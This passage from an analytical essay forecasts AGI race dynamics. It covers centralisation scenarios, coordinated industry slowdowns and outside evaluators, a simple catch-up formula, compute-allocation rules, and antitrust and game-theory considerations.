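Pavel and colleagues designed the grid with the same four results in both columns, so the match isn't evidence that centralisation makes no difference. They also chose scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood. They think the degree of centralisation matters a great deal.

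The assumptions behind the scenarios are more useful to a forecaster. In the scenario where democracies lead together, AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, so the democracies can let many people use it. In the one where the United States leads alone, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control. In the third row, AGI spreads to everyone because it is cheap and export controls fail.

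These examples suggest that centralisation depends partly on the technology. If a cheap new architecture let a small company build AGI, a government could merge all the big laboratories and still not have the only project. A forecast of the number of contenders should therefore account for the cost of training and the balance between attack and defence, as well as government announcements.

### Slowing down together

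Companies can also coordinate without merging. After the July 2026 hacking incident, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower gains in capability, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its supporters. According to Townhall, the developers then agreed in the White House accord to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories.

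The effect of a slowdown on who leads would depend on how it worked. If every developer progressed at half speed, the order would stay the same, although a follower four months behind would need eight months to reach the leader's current position. If they all agreed to a limit on capability, the followers would catch up within months. Once the limit ended, whoever had the most chips or the best unpublished research might take the lead.

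If only some developers slowed down, the others could overtake them. Suppose the leader is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $s$ of its normal speed, while its rival continues at full speed. The rival draws level after

$$\frac{L}{1-s}$$

months. In the first months of 2026, the best open models, which come mainly from China, were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If the closed laboratories had then halved their speed, the open models could have caught up in eight months. It would probably have taken longer, because followers learn a lot from the leaders and would have had less to copy.

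Rules about how companies use their computing power would favour some companies over others. A Townhall column arguing that AI companies should cure diseases rather than race proposes that they use at least 75% of their computing power to run AI for customers and others. It cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% for this. Suppose a large company uses 60% of its million chips for research, and a smaller laboratory uses all of its 200,000. The large company has three times as many research chips. If both could use only 25% of their chips for research, it would have five times as many. The rule would slow both down, but it would also make the large company more likely to lead.

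Such agreements may break antitrust law, since competitors would be jointly limiting what they develop. A Townhall column mentions a request for an exemption but considers it unnecessary now that the accord exists. An American exemption would not bind Chinese companies. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study when rivals in the race might cooperate. It argues that growing shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could give them a reason to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

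The outside evaluators could help with forecasting even if nobody slowed down. They would see the companies' unreleased models, which public rankings mostly leave out, and could compare how far along each laboratory really was. Everyone else would benefit only if the evaluators were free to publish what they found.
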